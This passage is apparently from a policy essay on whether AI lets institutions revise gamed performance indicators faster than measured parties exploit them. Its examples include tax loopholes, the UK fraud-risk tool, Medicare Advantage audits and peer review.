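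Some indicators have a second source that is easy to consult. A labour ministry can compare a training centre's placements with payroll tax records, and a health authority can count deaths from death certificates. Others have no such source. Nobody can repeat last month's appointment to see how complex it was, and no physical measurement can confirm how lonely or satisfied someone felt. Social workers' case notes and patients' reports of pain are similarly hard to check. An institution revising one of these indicators has to secure the data as it collects them, because it will have little to check them against later.

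## Whether AI speeds up revision as well

The sceptics' best argument about the future is that AI makes it easier for institutions to search a measure for weaknesses before they pay anyone based on it. In job training, officials usually learned of a loophole only after a centre had used it.

### Testing a rule before adopting it

Schneier argued in the 2021 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center that a model that can find loopholes in existing tax law can also find them in a bill. Legislators, journalists or watchdogs could use it to do so. Publishing a loophole does not close it, but lawmakers would at least have to debate it before anyone had made money from it. Schneier expected a dangerous transition, because older laws were never tested this way, but thought that defence would win after that.

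*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find 271 security flaws in Firefox, and then fixed them. Software companies can fix a flaw in days, while countries usually take years to amend a tax code. Several U.S. administrations have tried and failed to close the "carried interest" loophole, which lets investment managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income. Everyone involved already knew about the loophole, so a better search would not have helped.

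*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would run this kind of test on American tax law. Congressional staff would use it on bills, the IRS on draft rulings and judges' clerks on draft opinions. It would look for ways to save tax by combining the new text with existing law.

One of their examples is a 1974 IRS ruling about companies that pay for another company's shares with their own. The IRS decided that the buyer's "basis" in the new shares, roughly their cost for tax purposes, was zero. The ruling looked harsh because a low basis usually means more tax later. But another part of the tax code taxed certain American investments by foreign subsidiaries according to their basis. The accounting firm PwC told clients they could combine the two rules to bring foreign cash home untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, 32 years after issuing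 it.

Checking a new rule for loopholes takes far less computing than searching all the old ones. Suppose tax law consists of 100,000 texts and every strategy combines two of them. Checking one new ruling against the rest means examining 100,000 pairs, while searching the existing law means examining almost 5 billion. Blair-Stanek and colleagues worried that large accounting firms could afford the bigger search more easily than the IRS could. They suggested requiring taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools that the public cannot use. Exempting public tools looks too generous now that anyone can pay to use a model that can search legal texts.

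Tax authorities have mostly used AI to look for suspicious patterns in returns, which can reveal a strategy only after people have used it. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) notes that only a handful of studies had tried to identify loopholes in advance. The Shelter Check researchers later tested models on 36 tax strategies, and no model succeeded consistently.

A payment formula has fewer rules to check than the tax code. If a health ministry's blood-pressure measure has 200 provisions, the model has only 19,900 pairs of provisions to check. But checking the text would miss much of the gaming. A clinic that rounds 147 down to 140 is exploiting how its nurses work, so the ministry would also have to describe that work to the model.

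The search would have to be very thorough, because a clinic needs only one loophole. Suppose a draft measure has ten loopholes, and the ministry's model is equally likely to find each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each loophole | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 61% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first row uses the share of known loopholes that the trained model found in SocioHack's real rule systems. If clinics search with the same model as the ministry, they will tend to miss the loopholes it missed, so the ministry's position is better than the table suggests. Its position gets worse when a stronger model comes out. *Can we rely on law* describes a hypothetical bill that officials draft with a leading model, but newer models find loopholes in it by the time it takes effect three months later. The ministry would therefore need to repeat the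 test with each new model and have the power to act on the results.

### What governments use now

Britain has built a tool of this kind for assessing fraud risk. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment (FRA) Accelerator* (2026) explains that officials upload a scheme's documents and the tool drafts a list of who might defraud it, how, and with what effect. Fraud specialists must review every draft. According to feedback from the pilot, an assessment takes about half a day, down from a few days. The UK government's September 2025 press release, *Record fraud crackdown saves half a billion for public services*, reports that the tool cut the time needed to identify risks by 80 percent in early tests.

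These results measure speed, but not how many of the frauds people later attempted were on the tool's list. A ministry would need to know that before relying on the tool.

OECD's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* (2026) credits the tool with recovering £480 million in the year to April 2025, but this appears to be a mistake. The government announced the tool only in September 2025 and attributes the savings to comparing records it already held. For example, officials stopped over £68 million in wrongful pension payments by finding payments that had continued after the pensioner died. Like the auditors and road tests that exposed earlier gaming, this method depended on a second source of information.

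Medicare, the American health programme for older people, plans to use AI to audit an indicator, the diagnoses that private insurers record for their members. It pays these insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, so they can earn more by recording more diagnoses, whether or not their members are sicker. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) cites an official estimate that Medicare pays these insurers 14 percent, or $76 billion, more than it would spend on similar people itself. Extra diagnoses explain only part of that difference.

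The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) audits samples of medical records to see whether they support the diagnoses. Before 2025 it audited no more than 60 insurer contracts a year, and audits took over a decade, according to Manatt's *Dr. Oz Launches New Era of Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. In May 2025 the agency announced it would audit every eligible contract. RISE Health's *CMS update* describes a plan to hire 2,000 medical coders, support them with AI, and give insurers three months instead of five to submit records.

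Insurers objected, and the agency restored the five months. The agency had 40 coders before the expansion, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026). In a January 2026 memo, CMS was still planning to acquire the AI tool, and said that human coders would make every decision that could lead to a repayment. The planned increase in capacity therefore came mainly from hiring.

A court decision may matter more than either. Becker's *CMS says Medicare Advantage overpayment recoveries ‘will begin soon’* reports that a federal court in Texas struck down parts of the audit rule, limiting the agency's power to apply a sample's results to all of an insurer's members. Suppose an audit of 200 members finds an average overpayment of $500, and the insurer has 100,000 members. The agency could recover $50 million if it can apply that average to every member, but only $100,000 if it is limited to the 200 it audited.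 No plausible saving on coders would make up the difference. The government has appealed.

### Cheaper checking in peer review

Submissions to arXiv rose faster than its moderators could handle them. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI could reverse this kind of decline in review by making scientific claims easier to check.

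In their model, reviewers have B hours, receive R claims and need C hours to check each one properly. The share they can verify is

q = B ÷ (R × C)

up to a maximum of 1. Reviewers judge the rest by appearances, such as polished writing or a small gain on a benchmark. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r is the variance of the errors in those superficial judgements divided by the variance of the papers' true value.

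Authors divide their effort between real work and polish according to the share verified, q, because polish raises their score only when nobody checks. If (1 − q) times the value of polish exceeds the value of the first bit of real work, an author who cares only about the score does no real work.

In an invented example, B is 50,000 hours and r is 3. The value of additional real work falls steadily from 1 to 0 as real work grows to take up all of an author's effort, while the value of polish is 1.5.

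| Case | Claims | Hours per check | Share verified | Correlation (ρ) | Effort on real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 0.76 | 25% |
| AI doubles the claims | 20,000 | 10 | 25% | 0.61 | 0% |
| AI also speeds up checking | 20,000 | 4 | 62.5% | 0.84 | 44% |

In the last row, reviewers handle twice as many claims as before and judge them better. The middle row illustrates the warning in You et al. that scores can look respectable after authors no longer have a reason to do real work.

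The formula assumes that every score combines checked and unchecked judgement. If reviewers instead fully checked half the papers and guessed at the rest, the term (1 − q) would not be squared, and the correlation in the first row would be 0.63. More checking would still help. But the model is theoretical, and its prediction of collapse assumes that checking capacity stays fixed while the number of claims grows.

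The kind of AI tool also matters. Software that reruns a paper's code with different random starting points adds a check on the results, but software that predicts a human reviewer's score adds none, and authors can learn to write for it. A paper by You and colleagues cites a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could also satisfy the assistant with invented justifications.

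Rerunning a program costs very little, but someone still has to visit a patient to measure her blood pressure. This kind of recovery is therefore more likely for indicators based on code, calculations or documents than for those based on people's bodies or experiences.

### Which parts of a revision get faster

Suppose a ministry takes five years to revise its blood-pressure measure. The table divides those 60 months into steps and gives a guess at how long each would take with AI.

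| Step | Months before AI | Months with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting gaming | 18 | 6 | Getting data that clinics don't control |
| Diagnosing the cause | 6 | 2 | Visiting clinics to learn what staff actually do |
| Drafting a new measure | 6 | 1 | Agreeing what it should reward |
| Testing it | 3 | 2 | Trying it in real clinics |
| Waiting for outcome data | 12 | 12 | Strokes and deaths have to occur before anyone can count them |
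| Consulting and adopting | 6 | 6 | Comment periods, votes and lawsuits |
| Keeping the series comparable | 9 | 9 | Running the old and new versions together |
| Total | 60 | 38 | |

AI cuts the time the first four steps take by two-thirds, but the whole revision still takes over three years. The ministry could save another nine months without AI by running the two versions together while it waits for the outcome data.

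Waiting for outcomes took longest in job training, where the evaluation lasted seven years. Better prediction can sometimes shorten the wait. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, found that data from the first six quarters of a job-training experiment in California could have predicted the programme's effect on employment over nine years. A ministry could use this method to judge a new measure early, but the prediction is itself an indicator, so Goodhart's law would apply to it if the ministry started paying for good early results.

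Two Medicare decisions in 2026 show how little the adoption of a revision can depend on analysis. In January, CMS proposed a new version of the formula that turns diagnoses into payments, based on more recent data. In April it postponed the change, saying that insurers needed time to adjust to the current version, which it had phased in between 2024 and 2026. The current version uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, according to *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* (Becker's), so payments in 2027 will depend on a formula built from nine-year-old diagnoses.

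The same April announcement closed a loophole. Insurers search patients' records for diagnoses that no doctor submitted, and from 2027 CMS will generally ignore any that are not linked to an appointment. This change took about three months from proposal to final decision because the agency could include it in its annual update of payment rates. KFF reports that the change should reduce average payments by 1.5 percent. The agency made an exception for people who switch insurers, which may give insurers a reason to concentrate their searches on new members.

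Keeping a series comparable can also take a long time. The United States started work on a new questionnaire for its monthly employment survey in 1986 and introduced it in January 1994. For 18 months before the change, the government tried the new version on about 12,000 households a month while continuing the old survey. The first comparison suggested that the new questionnaire would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, but later analysis found a much smaller effect. Even with faster software, the government would still have needed to ask both sets of questions for more than a year, because employment changes with the seasons.

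AI can help more when a revision changes only how an office classifies its data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses software to assign most of the codes in its survey of workplace injuries. Alexander Measure, a researcher there, estimated that a neural network made 39 percent fewer errors than the manual process. If an office has kept the original descriptions, such software could reclassify decades of records under a new definition within days, but it could not supply information that was never collected.

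### Whether the reviser wants to change the number

Parties that profit from an indicator will defend it. When CMS proposed its new Medicare formula, the payment notice that included it drew a record of nearly 47,000 comments. Insurers warned of higher costs and reduced benefits, and their campaign included thousands of identical letters. KFF reports that the final decision raised average payments by nearly 5 percent, about twice the increase first proposed, largely because the agency postponed the formula. The letters may have had little influence compared with the insurers' other lobbying.

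Insurers also fight over Medicare's star ratings, which measure the quality of their plans and affect what the government pays them. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*, describes a growing number of lawsuits from insurers that want the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to recalculate their scores. Hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake. In November CMS proposed changes to the ratings that would cut payments by more than $100 billion over ten years. Pifer Parduhn (2026) calls litigation "all but certain" in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*.

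AI makes this old problem worse by making opposition easier to mount. A model can write thousands of different letters, which are harder for officials to recognise as a campaign than identical ones. The United States had trouble with mass comments even before such models existed. In 2017 it received 22 million comments on internet regulation, perhaps half of them under stolen identities, according to the essay for the Belfer Center. Officials can use AI to group comments by argument, which would help them read faster but would not weaken a lobby that legislators want to please.

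Some officials also benefit from the old number. Suppose clinics report that 70 percent of patients meet the blood-pressure target, and independent nurses find that only 61 percent do. If the ministry switches to the nurses' figures, the minister has to explain an apparent fall of nine percentage points. The temptation to keep the clinics' figures exists without AI, but if AI helps clinics inflate their scores faster, an honest revision will look like a larger failure.

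Giving the decision to an outside body can help. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which is independent of the police, withdrew its quality label from police-recorded crime figures in England and Wales after evidence that forces were failing to record crimes. Inspectors later estimated that the police had left out 19 percent of the crimes reported to them. Cheap AI analysis could let more outsiders make such checks, if they can get the data.

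The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a less deliberate obstacle in *Value Capture* (2024). People with rich values that are hard to put into words enter a setting that offers a simple version of them, often a number, and begin to reason from the simple version. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about the step count. An official in this position sees the clinics' recorded share rise, sincerely believes that patients are healthier and has no reason to look for gaming.

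Value capture also predates AI. An assistant that shows officials clinic rankings every morning and suggests ways to improve them could plausibly strengthen it, although there seems to be no study of this. The same assistant could remind officials of what the rankings leave out if the ministry asked for that and supplied other evidence.

The closest thing to a new problem is advice from AI trained on the indicator itself. Suppose a ministry trains a model on ten years of clinic records to predict which policies raise the recorded share, then asks it to choose between two replacements for the blood-pressure measure: one based on clinics' own readings, which closely matches the old figures, and one based on nurses' visits, which does not. The model will probably choose the clinics' readings, because it was trained to treat the old figures as correct. You et al. make the same objection to AI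 reviewers that imitate human scores, which they expect to repeat the scores' blind spots.

Human advisers can make this mistake too, but a doctor on an advisory panel has usually seen patients whose records were wrong. A ministry that replaces the panel with the model loses that experience, and the model's answer may look like independent confirmation. The ministry could reduce the risk by judging the model against the nurses' measurements instead of the clinics' records.

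### What each side can bring

The people being measured usually know more about the work than the institution revising the indicator, which is why it pays them to do the work. They may also think and act faster. AI can narrow the gap in speed, because a ministry can buy the same computing power as a clinic, but it does much less to narrow the gap in knowledge. A ministry can't use a model to discover that nurses in one town keep only the lowest of three readings unless something in its data shows it.

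Clinics will often have newer models than officials as well. The OECD's July 2026 entry lists GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, as the model behind Britain's fraud tool. By May 2026 the public could use GPT-5.5. *Can we rely on law* expects public bodies to adopt AI late and unevenly, but points out that a government could arrange exclusive access to the strongest models. Anthropic set a partial precedent in software when it first offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies so that they could fix their own products. If AI developers gave ministries a few weeks with each new model before releasing it, officials could test their payment rules before clinics did.

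The ministry can compare data from all 500 clinics, while each clinic sees mainly its own records. But the clinics know how they produced those records and which figures they would rather not explain. The ministry can gain some of this knowledge by hiring former clinic managers who have gamed the indicators. They will be most useful in their first years, before practices change.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. The ministry may have ten analysts working on this measure, while 500 managers can each spend an afternoon looking for weaknesses in it. AI makes the managers more productive as well as the analysts.

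The ministry's greatest advantage is its legal authority to change the definition, demand software logs, inspect without warning and take money back. It can also leave clinics fewer loopholes by writing a broad standard, such as a rule that clinics earn bonuses only for real improvements in care. Tax courts do something similar when they judge a transaction by its substance rather than its form.

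Broad standards make life less predictable for honest clinics, and someone has to judge each case. If 400 clinics use AI to write appeals and each appeal takes three working days to judge, one adjudicator will need about five years to decide them all. *Can we rely on law* concludes that regulators will have the advantage if they use powers like these and change how they work, but that private actors will have it if legal institutions barely change. It also doubts that governments could protect the whole legal system the way they might protect a few important rules.

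A ministry can therefore revise its measures faster than clinics can game them, even if the clinics have better models. It would need a regular source of data from outside the clinics, authority to change the payment rules every year without new legislation, and a decision-maker who would not be harmed by a lower figure. It should also test each draft with the newest model it can get. A ministry that uses AI only to draft documents faster will probably fall behind, even with the best model available, if it still relies on the clinics' own records for information about patients and needs the clinics' consent to change the measure.
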